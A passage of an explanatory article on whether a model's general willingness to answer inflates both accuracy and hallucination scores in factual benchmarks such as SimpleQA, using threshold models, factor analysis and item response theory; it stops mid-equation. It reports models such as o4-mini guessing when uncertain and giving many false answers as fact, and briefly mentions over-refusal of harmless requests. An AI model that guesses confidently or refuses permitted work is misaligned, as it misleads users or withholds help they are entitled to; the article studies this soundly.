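# Answer propensity as a hidden common factor behind accuracy and fabrication scores

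## What accuracy and fabrication scores count, and what the hypothesis says

Answer propensity is a language model's general tendency to answer when it could decline, considered apart from what the model knows. The idea comes up in factual testing, where evaluators ask a model short questions, often without web access, and count its right and wrong answers. Developers often publish the two counts side by side as "accuracy" and "hallucination rate" (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). A model that answers nearly everything has more chances to be both right and wrong than a model that often replies "I don't know". If models differ much in how often they answer, both scores partly measure answer propensity, in addition to any knowledge or honesty they reflect.

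### One question, three outcomes

SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the grading with the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is right and "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. "I don't know" and advice to look the match up online are both abstentions, which SimpleQA labels "not attempted". A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as wrong, because part of it contradicts the reference answer.

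Suppose that out of N questions a model gets R right, gets W wrong and declines the rest. Four rates follow.

- Attempt rate, (R + W) / N: the share of questions to which the model gives a specific answer, right or wrong.
- Accuracy, R / N: right answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined.
- Fabrication rate, W / N: wrong answers as a share of all questions.
- Conditional accuracy, R / (R + W): right answers as a share of the questions the model attempted.

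"Fabrication" is a loose word for W, which counts every wrong answer, whatever its cause. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. This answer is outdated, but the model didn't make it up. A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers from nine Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of a model's wrong answers, depending on the model, at least 20% of the probability for the first word or word fragment was on the start of a correct answer. That probably overstates how often the model knew the answer, since right and wrong answers can start the same way, as Adam Smith and Adam Levine do.

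### The SimpleQA comparison

Two small OpenAI models from 2025 show how far the rates can diverge. The scores are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about its research, adds the abstentions. Dividing those figures gives the last three rows of the table.

| SimpleQA, no web access | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
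| Wrong, of all questions (fabrication rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Declined, of all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Right, of attempted questions (conditional accuracy) | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini. Out of every hundred questions, it attempted 51 more and gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributes this to guessing when uncertain. That explanation is plausible, but the figures alone cannot establish it, because the models were trained differently and some of the gap may come from differences in their knowledge.

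GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 of 48 attempted questions right (46%) and o4-mini got 24 of 99 (24%), but this conditional accuracy does not settle the matter either, because a model can raise it by skipping all but the easiest questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual tests that reports a "hedging rate" beside its accuracy scores, notes that guessing is the best strategy for plain accuracy, while accuracy on attempted questions rewards declining to answer.

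### What "hallucination rate" divides by

Published hallucination rates use at least three denominators. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two OpenAI models with downloadable weights, divides wrong answers by all questions, and the SimpleQA figures in the GPT-5 card fit the same definition. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions only. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 specialist questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide by all responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions. Their rate is meant to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it does not know the answer.

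The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of models by hallucination rate. Wei and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of SimpleQA questions right, got 19.6% wrong and declined the rest, while GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. GPT-4o's hallucination rate is therefore about three times Haiku's over all questions. Over attempted questions, Haiku's rate is higher, at about 79% against 61%. Over questions not answered correctly, GPT-4o's is higher, at 98% against 21%. For longer answers, the denominator can be the number of factual claims, as in OpenAI's reports of the share of individual claims that contain an error in replies to everyday ChatGPT prompts.

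### Latent factors and loadings

To claim that one trait lies behind several scores is to posit a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the way scores vary together. The method comes from psychology, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, gives the example of openness to experience. Researchers can't measure openness directly, as they can height, and any single survey question is a poor guide because the wording may confuse people or the respondent may be tired. But if people who score high on one question also tend to score high on a dozen related ones, that pattern is evidence of something the questions share. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the version for language models, in which models replace respondents and benchmarks replace survey questions. The analysis then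 separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each.

A loading measures how strongly, and in which direction, a score is related to the factor. With a single factor and scores on a common scale, loadings run from −1 to 1, and the square of a loading is the share of that score's variation that the factor accounts for. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the method to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounts for at least about 58% of the variation in each.

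Evaluators infer a common factor from many tests because single benchmarks are unreliable. Test questions leak into training data, and answer keys contain mistakes. The factor should be less affected by the faults of any one test, and it may predict performance on tasks nobody has tried yet. The analyst has to decide what the factor means by looking at the loadings, and can name it wrongly. Kearns argues that factors researchers had labelled as capabilities were often stand-ins for model size. He also doubts that released models form a proper statistical population, since companies may hold back the ones that test badly.

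### The hypothesis

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) contains an early description of the pattern. On PersonQA, a test of public facts about people, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said the cause needed more research. If the hallucination rates are shares of all questions, o3 attempted about 92% of the questions and o1 about 63%.

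The answer-propensity hypothesis generalizes this observation. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how readily they answer, a model that answers readily on one factual test also does so on others, and this readiness raises both accuracy and the fabrication rate. Answer propensity is then a latent factor on which both scores load positively.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes what amounts to the pure case. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is similar except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B has higher accuracy, but it also gives all the false answers.

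If the hypothesis is right, accuracy and the fabrication rate should rise together among models of similar knowledge, and a model's attempt rate on one test should help predict both of its scores on another. Making a single model more willing to answer without changing its knowledge should also raise both scores. The two scores need not depend equally on answer propensity. On hard questions most extra answers will be wrong, so the fabrication rate may rise a lot and accuracy hardly at all, as in the comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini.

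Yeom and colleagues make a similar-sounding proposal, tracing both helpfulness and confident error to a single tendency to settle firmly on an answer. They say instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) strengthens this tendency. Their experiments examine which answer a model settles on, but not whether it declines to answer.

### Three rival explanations

General capability may drive both scores. In the model card for its gpt-oss models, OpenAI attributes their weak results to size, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. On this account, a more capable model gets more questions right and fewer wrong, so the two scores load on a general capability factor with opposite signs and are only weakly related among models of equal capability. Jackson and colleagues report cases that don't fit this pattern well. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well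 on an index of general ability but had high hallucination rates, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on their factual test than several more capable models. However, their hallucination rate is very sensitive to how often a model declines, so these cases don't cleanly test what drives wrong answers as a share of all questions. Capability and answer propensity could also both affect the scores. In a sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones, differences in knowledge could make the correlation between the scores negative and hide a real effect of willingness to answer.

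Knowing when to answer may be a skill separate from willingness to answer. Two models might each get 40 of 100 questions right when made to answer them all, and each decline 50 when allowed to. If one declines only questions it would have missed, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong. If the other declines at random, it gets about 20 right and 30 wrong. The first then has about twice the accuracy and a third of the fabrications, with the same knowledge and attempt rate. If this skill accounts for most of the differences between models, those with higher accuracy should fabricate less at any given attempt rate, and training could reduce wrong answers without losing right ones.

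Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, try to measure the skill directly with a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. When they used prompts to make five models more or less cautious, accuracy changed a great deal, while the index changed by only 0.07 on average. That average understates the changes because rises in some models cancel falls in others. Ignoring sign, the mean change is nearer 0.18, and the index for Gemma-3-12B moved by 0.42. Still, the index moved much less than accuracy did, which is some reason to treat the skill and the willingness to answer as separate.

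The shared factor may also be a product of the test. Right, wrong and declined answers always add up to 100%, so among models that never decline, those with lower accuracy must have equally higher fabrication scores, whatever their other traits. Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if confident, and a model that follows instructions closely may decline more for that reason alone. Wei and colleagues kept a question in SimpleQA only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models got it wrong, so guesses on the test are unusually likely to fail. If the test is the source, the factor should change with the prompt, the grader and the choice of questions, and a model's attempt rate on one test should poorly predict its attempt rate on another.

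Three models allow a rough check because they appear both in the SimpleQA results and in those of Bang and colleagues, who wrote their questions from Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions on SimpleQA and 4% on the Wikipedia test, while Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% and 64%, and Claude 3 Sonnet 75% and 57%. The gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's appears on both tests, but three models are very few, and the tests are similar, with short, trivia-like questions in both.

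### Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing harmful requests

A model can also decline because a request is harmful. Evaluators score this kind of refusal separately, along with over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request that the model could have met. OpenAI's example of over-refusal is declining to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. Whether a single disposition underlies both abstention and refusal is an open empirical question. If one does, refusal tests could serve as evidence about factual tests.

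Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for a mechanism common to both kinds of refusal in small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might ask for the phone number of someone who does not exist, which the model cannot know, and the phone number of a real person, whose privacy it should protect. Each of these prompts is paired with a harmless version that the model should answer. For both kinds of refusal, they measured how the model's internal activity shifts between the refused prompt and its harmless version. The two shifts point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agree most (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation).

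The overlap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals is asymmetric. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above chance.

Shared mechanisms inside a model do not show that models that often say "I don't know" also often refuse harmful requests. Showing that requires scores from many models, and the early evidence leans against it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found a correlation of just 0.01 between a factor for strictness in refusing and a factor for truthfulness. This evidence is indirect, since truthfulness is not the same as abstention, but it is enough reason not to assume that one disposition explains both abstention and refusal.

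## How willingness to answer can move both scores at once

A model's accuracy is its attempt rate times the share of its attempts that are right. Its fabrication rate is the same attempt rate times the share that are wrong. With a for attempt rate, p for conditional accuracy, A for accuracy and F for the fabrication rate:

A = a·p

F = a·(1 − p)

A model that gets 60% of its attempts right will get 24 right and 16 wrong if it attempts 40 of 100 questions. If it attempts 80 with the same success rate, both scores double, to 48 right and 32 wrong.

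The same quantities have other names in research on selective prediction, which studies systems that may decline to predict. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a is the "coverage" and 1 − p is the "selective risk", and a cutoff on the model's confidence sets the trade-off between them.

### When the two scores correlate

Greater willingness to answer (a) raises both the accuracy and fabrication scores, while a higher chance that an answer is right (p) raises accuracy and lowers fabrication by turning wrong answers into right ones. The correlation between the scores across a group of models therefore depends on whether a or p varies more.

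Suppose for now that a and p are independent, so that how often a model answers carries no information about how often its answers are right. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of a across models, and m and s² the mean and variance of p. The covariance of A and F is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For any quantity, the average of the square is the squared mean plus the variance, and independence allows the averages of a and p to be multiplied:

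Average of A·F = (μ² + σ²)·(m(1 − m) − s²)

Average of A × average of F = μ²·m(1 − m)

Cov(A, F) = σ²·m(1 − m) − s²(μ² + σ²)

The correlation is this covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. The variance is σ²m² + s²(μ² + σ²) for accuracy and σ²(1 − m)² + s²(μ² + σ²) for the fabrication rate.

Suppose the models in a hypothetical group attempt 70% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (μ = 0.7, σ = 0.25), and get half of their attempts right on average (m = 0.5). The table shows the result for two values of s, the standard deviation of conditional accuracy.

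| Spread in conditional accuracy (s) | Covariance of A and F | Correlation of A and F | Share of each score's variance due to attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.0101 | +0.48 | 74% |
| 0.2 | −0.0065 | −0.17 | 41% |

The sign changes at s ≈ 0.17. Below that value, the spread in attempt rates has the larger effect, so models with more right answers also tend to have more wrong ones. Above it, the spread in conditional accuracy has the larger effect, so more accurate models tend to fabricate less. Attempt rates vary by the same amount in both rows.

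A negative correlation is therefore weak evidence against the answer-propensity hypothesis. At s = 0.2, attempt rate still correlates at 0.64 with both accuracy and the fabrication rate, but differences in conditional accuracy hide its effect when the two scores are compared directly. A sample that mixes very weak and very strong models has a large s, so it can hide the effect too.

Test difficulty also matters. If the average conditional accuracy is 20% instead of 50%, with s = 0.1 and the attempt rates as before, the correlation falls to about +0.23. Attempt rate then accounts for 88% of the variance in the fabrication rate but only 31% of the variance in accuracy. On a hard test, a hallucination score can mostly measure how often models answer, even when accuracy depends mostly on other factors.

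### A model with a confidence threshold

A model with any self-knowledge will decline the questions it is least sure of, which raises its conditional accuracy, so independence is a convenient but unrealistic assumption. In a simple representation of this behavior, a model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold t and declines otherwise. A higher answer propensity then corresponds to a lower t.

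Suppose that confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers the model holds with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and that questions are spread evenly over all confidence levels from 0 to 1. Adding up the chance of being right, c, over all confidence levels above t gives the accuracy. Adding up 1 − c gives the fabrication rate:

A = (1 − t²)/2

F = (1 − t)²/2

| Threshold t | Attempted | Right (accuracy) | Wrong (fabrication rate) | Right, of attempted |
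|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 90% |

These models have the same knowledge, and each would get half the questions right if it had to answer them all. Their accuracy ranges from 18% to 50% and their fabrication rate from 2% to 50%, and the model with the highest accuracy also has the highest fabrication rate. The two scores rise together even though p now falls as a rises (p = 1 − a/2).

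If a model lowers its threshold and keeps all its earlier answers, neither its number of right answers nor its number of wrong ones can fall, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated or unevenly spread. Calibration determines the mix of answers it adds. In a calibrated model, a question at threshold t has probability t of being answered correctly, so lowering a high threshold slightly adds mostly right answers, while lowering a low one adds mostly wrong ones. If confidence is also evenly spread, lowering t from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 19.5 right answers and 10.5 wrong ones per hundred questions, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds 12.5 right and 37.5 wrong.

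The SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini is more lopsided than either step. If the two models had the same knowledge, o4-mini's extra answers would have been right only about 4% of the time. An even spread of confidence evidently describes SimpleQA poorly, since models seem to have almost no idea about many of its questions.

C. K. Chow worked out the consequences of the threshold rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, restate the rule in terms of penalties. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and λ, between 0 and 1, for declining, then answering with confidence c has an expected penalty of 1 − c, so the best policy is to answer when c is at least 1 − λ. The threshold of 0.8 in the table is the best policy if the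 penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. If declining has no penalty, a system can do no better than to decline everything. Two models that have the same knowledge and are equally good at judging their own answers can thus have different thresholds because their training penalized errors differently.

Chow also showed that each further question declined at the threshold removes λ errors on average. The first refusals remove the most errors per question. In the example above, declining the 50 least certain questions removes 37.5 wrong answers, while declining the next 30 removes only 10.5.

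There is some evidence that language models behave roughly this way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first made models choose an answer, and measured confidence as the probability each model gave its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o became about 12 percentage points less likely to decline for each 10-point rise in its earlier confidence. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, and its behavior changed gradually on either side of that threshold.

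The option to decline lowered both of GPT-4o's scores. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Declining the same number of questions at random would have left about 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, so GPT-4o's choice of which questions to decline improved each score by only 2.4 points compared with chance. Its conditional accuracy changed little as its attempt rate fell in this experiment, which is closer to the independence model than to the table above.

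Under the same prompt, the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed declined to answer between 27% and 82% of the questions. The researchers excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4%. The prompt encouraged caution by warning, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, and models may differ in how strongly they respond to such a warning. They also differ in knowledge, so the range of abstention rates doesn't directly measure how much their thresholds for answering differ.

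### More knowledge at the same threshold

If the threshold stays at 0.5 and the model learns the answers to some questions for certain, its scores move in opposite directions, as the general-capability explanation predicts. When a model that starts from the even spread of confidence learns a random fifth of the answers in this way, its accuracy rises from 37.5% to 50% and its fabrication rate falls from 12.5% to 10%. If it learns two-fifths of them, the scores are 62.5% and 7.5%.

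Partial learning can have a different effect. Imagine 100 questions and three models, all with a threshold of 0.5.

- A model with 10% confidence in each answer declines everything, and gets 0 right and 0 wrong.
- A model with 60% confidence in each answer attempts everything, and gets 60 right and 40 wrong.
- A model with 90% confidence in each answer also attempts everything, and gets 90 right and 10 wrong.

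Between 60% and 90%, more knowledge moves the scores apart. Between 10% and 60%, it raises both, because the model now has guesses good enough to give as answers. Combes and Ferrie find a similar pattern in the physics problem of telling two quantum states apart. When the states are almost identical, the best strategy is to decline nearly every time (unless declining is penalized as heavily as a coin-flip guess is on average), so errors are rare. Errors are also rare when the states are easy to distinguish, and more common in between.

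This is a difficulty for the answer-propensity hypothesis, because two scores could rise together either when models have different thresholds or when they have the same threshold and different amounts of half-knowledge. It also means that attempt rate is not the same as answer propensity. The attempt rates in the list are 0%, 100% and 100%, but all three models are equally willing to answer at any given level of confidence.

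### Correlations forced by a fixed total

Because right, wrong and declined answers always add up to 100%, the share declined is D = 1 − A − F, and its variance must equal the variance of A + F. Rearranging gives an identity that holds for any group of models, whether or not a and p are independent:

Cov(A, F) = [Var(D) − Var(A) − Var(F)]/2

Accuracy and the fabrication rate are positively correlated exactly when the variance of the share declined is greater than the sum of the two scores' variances. A positive correlation therefore means that models differ a lot in how often they decline, and it adds no separate evidence about why they do.

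The fixed total also rules out some patterns of correlation. If accuracy goes up, the other two shares must together go down by the same amount, so accuracy must be negatively correlated with at least one of them. The same is true of the fabrication rate and of abstention, so at least two of the three pairs must be negatively correlated for any set of models.

Aitchison's *Compositional Data Analysis* traces warnings about this problem back to Karl Pearson's 1897 paper on spurious correlation. Researchers largely ignored that warning and a later one from the geologist Felix Chayes, who around 1960 criticized colleagues for correlating the proportions of different components in rocks, because the fixed total biases such correlations downward.

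The size of the bias is easy to work out in a symmetrical case. *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?*, a mathematical blog post, uses the example of a stick broken at random into three pieces. The total length is fixed, so if the pieces have equal variances σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then 0 = 3σ² + 6ρσ², and ρ = −1/2. Likewise, if the shares of right, wrong and declined answers had no structure beyond their fixed total, the correlation between accuracy and the fabrication rate would be −0.5, so zero is not a neutral baseline.

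Psychologists meet the same problem in questionnaires that make people rank statements against each other, where a higher score on one trait forces a lower score on another. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* notes that the scales have an average correlation of −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of scales. This built-in negative correlation distorts any attempt to check what the scales measure, especially if the underlying traits are positively correlated.

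The same distortion can affect factor analysis. On a single test, accuracy, the fabrication rate and the abstention rate add up to 100%, so any two determine the third. If an analyst enters all three and abstention varies most, accuracy and fabrication will load positively on one factor and abstention will load negatively. That factor will look just like answer propensity, but the fixed total guarantees the pattern. Scores from separate tests are better evidence because a model's attempt rate on one test does not mathematically constrain its attempt rate on another.

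Aitchison's remedy is to analyze ratios between the parts instead of the parts themselves. The ratio of right to wrong answers, p/(1 − p), stays the same if a model declines more questions at random, but changes if the model declines the questions it is least sure of. Ratios therefore remove the problem of the fixed total but do not separate knowledge from willingness to answer.

### A minimum number of wrong answers

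Accuracy has a ceiling that depends on what a model knows, and any attempts beyond that ceiling have to be wrong. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, make this precise as part of a study of whether longer reasoning helps models recall facts. They consider "arbitrary facts", such as a particular person's birthday, which a model cannot work out from general patterns. For a question with k equally likely candidate answers, they prove that

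F ≥ a − (I + log 2)/log k

Here a is the chance that the model answers, F is the chance that it answers wrongly, and I is the mutual information between the trained model and the right answer, which measures how much the model learned about that answer from training.

The proof starts from F = a − A, which holds because every attempt is either right or wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can identify the right answer among k candidates with a given amount of information, which gives an upper bound on A. Subtracting that bound from the attempt rate a gives the minimum for F.

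If a model has learned nothing about a birthday with 365 candidate dates, the ceiling on its accuracy is log 2/log 365, or about 12%. A model that always answers such questions must be wrong at least 88% of the time, and one that answers half of them must be wrong on at least 38% of all the questions. The bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, and it doesn't guarantee any errors when the model attempts fewer than 12% of the questions.

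Longer reasoning cannot raise this ceiling. A model reasoning without outside sources only reprocesses information it already has, and by the data-processing inequality, reprocessing never adds information about the right answer. A search tool can raise the ceiling because it brings in new information. The ceiling also matters less when one candidate answer is much more likely than the rest, since a model can then guess well without knowing the particular fact. Many real questions require reasoning as well as recall, and more computation can improve the reasoning.

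The bound guarantees many wrong answers when a model attempts many questions with little knowledge, but it doesn't imply that attempting more questions brings more right answers. Zhao and colleagues also say that their theory does not predict how often a model will answer. They observed in experiments that longer reasoning can make models attempt more questions, but they leave the cause open.

### The same scores from different models

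If a model gives more answers and keeps its earlier ones, neither score can fall. This arithmetic doesn't prove that existing models differ in their thresholds, and neither can a single set of scores. The cautious model in the table, with its threshold of 0.8, gets 18% right and 2% wrong and declines 80%. A much bolder model, with a threshold of 0.1, would get the same scores if it had 90% confidence in its answers to 20% of the questions and 5% confidence in its answers to the rest. If both models had to answer everything, the cautious one would get 50% right and the bold one 22%.

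Aitchison describes the same kind of ambiguity in a garden planter whose contents go from one-half water to two-thirds water overnight. Rain could have added water, or wind could have blown away soil and seed. The proportions are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as an empty rain gauge.

For language models, the outside evidence has to come from further measurements. Making models answer every question gives an estimate of knowledge that depends much less on the threshold. Comparing attempt rates among models that do equally well when made to answer gives a better indication of whether their thresholds differ, provided their confidence is similarly distributed. Repeating the comparison on unrelated tests can show whether a low threshold is a general trait of a model or a reaction to one set of questions. The sizes of σ and s in real groups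 of models also have to be measured, because they determine whether a difference in thresholds would produce a positive correlation between the two scores.

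## Measurement models that separate knowledge from willingness to respond

Educational testers faced this problem long before language models. Students may leave a question blank because they don't know the answer or because they are reluctant to risk a wrong one. Many tests encourage that reluctance by deducting marks for errors, a practice known as formula scoring. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* uses the word "omissiveness" for the tendency to skip questions under such rules. The study included deliberately obscure questions that few examinees could have known the answers to, so attempts at them presumably reflect willingness to guess more than knowledge.

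### When a blank carries information

Statisticians treat a skipped question as missing data, and the reason it is missing matters. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) describes the three standard cases. Let Y be the full set of right and wrong answers, including those test-takers would have given to questions they skipped, and let R record which answers are missing.

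- Missing completely at random: P(R | Y) = P(R). Skipping has nothing to do with any answer, as when a printer drops a page.
- Missing at random: P(R | Y) = P(R | observed part of Y). Skipping may depend on the answers a test-taker gave, but the missing answers add nothing further. An example is a test that offers its last ten questions only to people who did well on the first ten.
- Not missing at random: R depends on the missing answers themselves, even after allowing for the observed ones. An example is a student who skips the questions she would have got wrong.

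In the first two cases, an analyst can usually estimate ability from the observed answers alone, but in the third, doing so gives a biased estimate. Abstention by language models almost certainly belongs to the third case, since Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to answer more often when its confidence was low.

Guo and Xu also separate omitted questions, which a test-taker skips before going on to later ones, from questions at the end that the test-taker never reached. For a language model, the closest equivalent of an unreached question is a reply that hits a length limit before giving an answer. Counting such replies as abstentions would make a long-winded model look cautious.

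### Lord's second trait

The idea of modeling willingness to respond as a separate variable goes back to Lord (1983), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item Response Parameters When Some Responses Are Omitted*. According to Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, Lord proposed that observed responses depend on both the ability the test is meant to measure and the test-taker's "temperament", a second latent variable that represents the propensity to respond. The proposal was theoretical. In an earlier report with the same title, Lord (1982) showed that a simple, convenient treatment of omitted answers leads to contradictions. He offered a more rigorous model but recommended against practical use of the special cases he derived.

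Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, turned the idea into a working procedure. They used simulations to see how much the procedure could reduce the bias from ignoring missing answers, then applied it to a questionnaire on medical disability.

### One equation for responding and one for being right

Item response theory gives the chance that a particular test-taker answers a particular question correctly. In the two-parameter logistic model, that chance is

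P(right) = L(α(θ − β)), where L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If α = 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

The two-trait version adds an equation for whether the test-taker responds at all:

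P(responds) = L(κ(ω − δ))

Here ω is willingness to respond, δ measures how strongly the question discourages responses, and κ plays the same role as α in the first equation. The model also includes the correlation between θ and ω across test-takers. If it is positive, people with higher ability tend to respond more readily, so a blank is a sign of lower ability. If it is zero and nothing else links skipping to knowledge, blanks carry no information about ability and the analyst can ignore them.

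Bacci and Bartolucci connect the traits differently. They put ability directly into the equation for responding, on the grounds that better students are more confident of their answers:

log-odds of responding = γ₁θ + γ₂ω − δ

If the ratio of γ₁ to γ₂ is the same for every question, the two versions fit any data equally well, but ω has a different meaning in each. In the version with correlated traits, ω includes any extra willingness to respond that comes from having more answers worth giving. In Bacci and Bartolucci's version, ω is the willingness that remains after accounting for ability, which is closer to answer propensity.

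The two equations can also be drawn as a tree, and psychometricians call such models item response trees. The first fork separates responding from skipping, and the second separates right answers from wrong ones. The chance of a right answer is the chance of responding times the chance that a response is right, just as accuracy is attempt rate times conditional accuracy.

### A bold and a cautious model of equal knowledge

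This example uses a question with α = κ = 1 and β = δ = 0, and two language models with the same ability, θ = 1. The bold model has ω = 2 and the cautious model has ω = −1. We assume for now that whether a model responds doesn't depend on whether its answer would be right.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of responding | 88% | 27% |
| Chance of being right, if it responds | 73% | 73% |
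| Right | 64% | 20% |
| Wrong | 24% | 7% |
| Declined | 12% | 73% |
| Ability estimated with abstentions scored as wrong | 0.59 | −1.41 |
| Ability estimated with abstentions ignored | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show the estimates an evaluator would reach with many questions of this kind and known values of α and β. Scoring abstentions as wrong, as plain accuracy does, underestimates both models' knowledge and puts them two units apart, although their knowledge is identical. A real gap of that size would separate a model that knows 73% of the answers from one that knows 27%.

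Ignoring abstentions works here only because we assumed that whether a model skips a question doesn't depend on whether it would get it right. Suppose the cautious model is twice as likely to attempt a question it would get right as one it would get wrong, and its overall attempt rate stays the same. Then 84% of its attempts are right. Its true ability is still 1, but ignoring its abstentions gives an estimate of 1.69, and scoring them as wrong gives −1.22.

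Research on human tests suggests that neither scoring omitted answers as wrong nor treating them as missing is safe. *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, a 2010 report from the Educational Testing Service, notes that most international studies use one of these two treatments, and compares both with models that include an extra dimension for responding. Bacci and Bartolucci cite it among the works warning that both treatments bias the estimates and make comparisons between people unfair. Lord objected in 1974 that scoring an omission as wrong ignores the test-taker's chance of getting the question right. Frey and colleagues, in *Response Time-Based Treatment of Omitted Responses*, point out that treating omitted questions as if they had never been asked overestimates ability whenever people skip them partly because they lack it.

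Modeling omitted answers improves estimates, at least in simulations. Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, found that wrongly assuming missing answers could be ignored significantly increased estimation errors, and that adding a model of the missing answers largely solved the problem. Guo and Xu simulated 500 test-takers on 20 questions, with about 10% to 47% of answers missing. Their model estimated the true values more accurately than an analysis that excluded every test-taker who had left a blank.

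These tests somewhat favor the methods being tested, because a method tends to do well on data simulated from its own assumptions. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* warns that users may overestimate such methods for similar reasons. It distinguishes skipping that depends on the answer itself, on a general propensity to leave answers missing, or on both. A method built for one kind of skipping can fail on another.

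The cautious model that skips selectively is a case of the third kind. Guo and Xu allow for it by adding a term to the skipping equation, and this term depends on whether the answer would have been right. It represents the skill of knowing when to answer (close to sensitivity in signal detection theory), so the willingness trait represents only a general readiness to respond. With human test-takers, an analyst has to infer what the answers to skipped questions would have been. With a language model, an evaluator can ask the question again without the option to decline and observe the answer, which makes the term much easier to estimate.

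Ordinary item response models of language models leave willingness out. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted three of them to more than 100 models on translated mathematics and multiple-choice tests, recording each response only as correct or not. The most elaborate has a guessing parameter, c:

P(right) = c + (1 − c)·L(α(θ − β))

The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a model with minimal ability gets a question right. It can't represent answer propensity, because it belongs to the question and is the same for every model. Leaving out willingness to respond probably does little harm on tests where models rarely decline. On a test like SimpleQA, where some models decline most questions and others almost none, the same coding would make much of the difference in willingness look like a difference in ability.

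### Factor analysis needs several tests

Item response models work from answers to individual questions, but developers often publish only overall scores. Factor analysis can be applied to those. With each score rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the one-factor model is

x = λf + e

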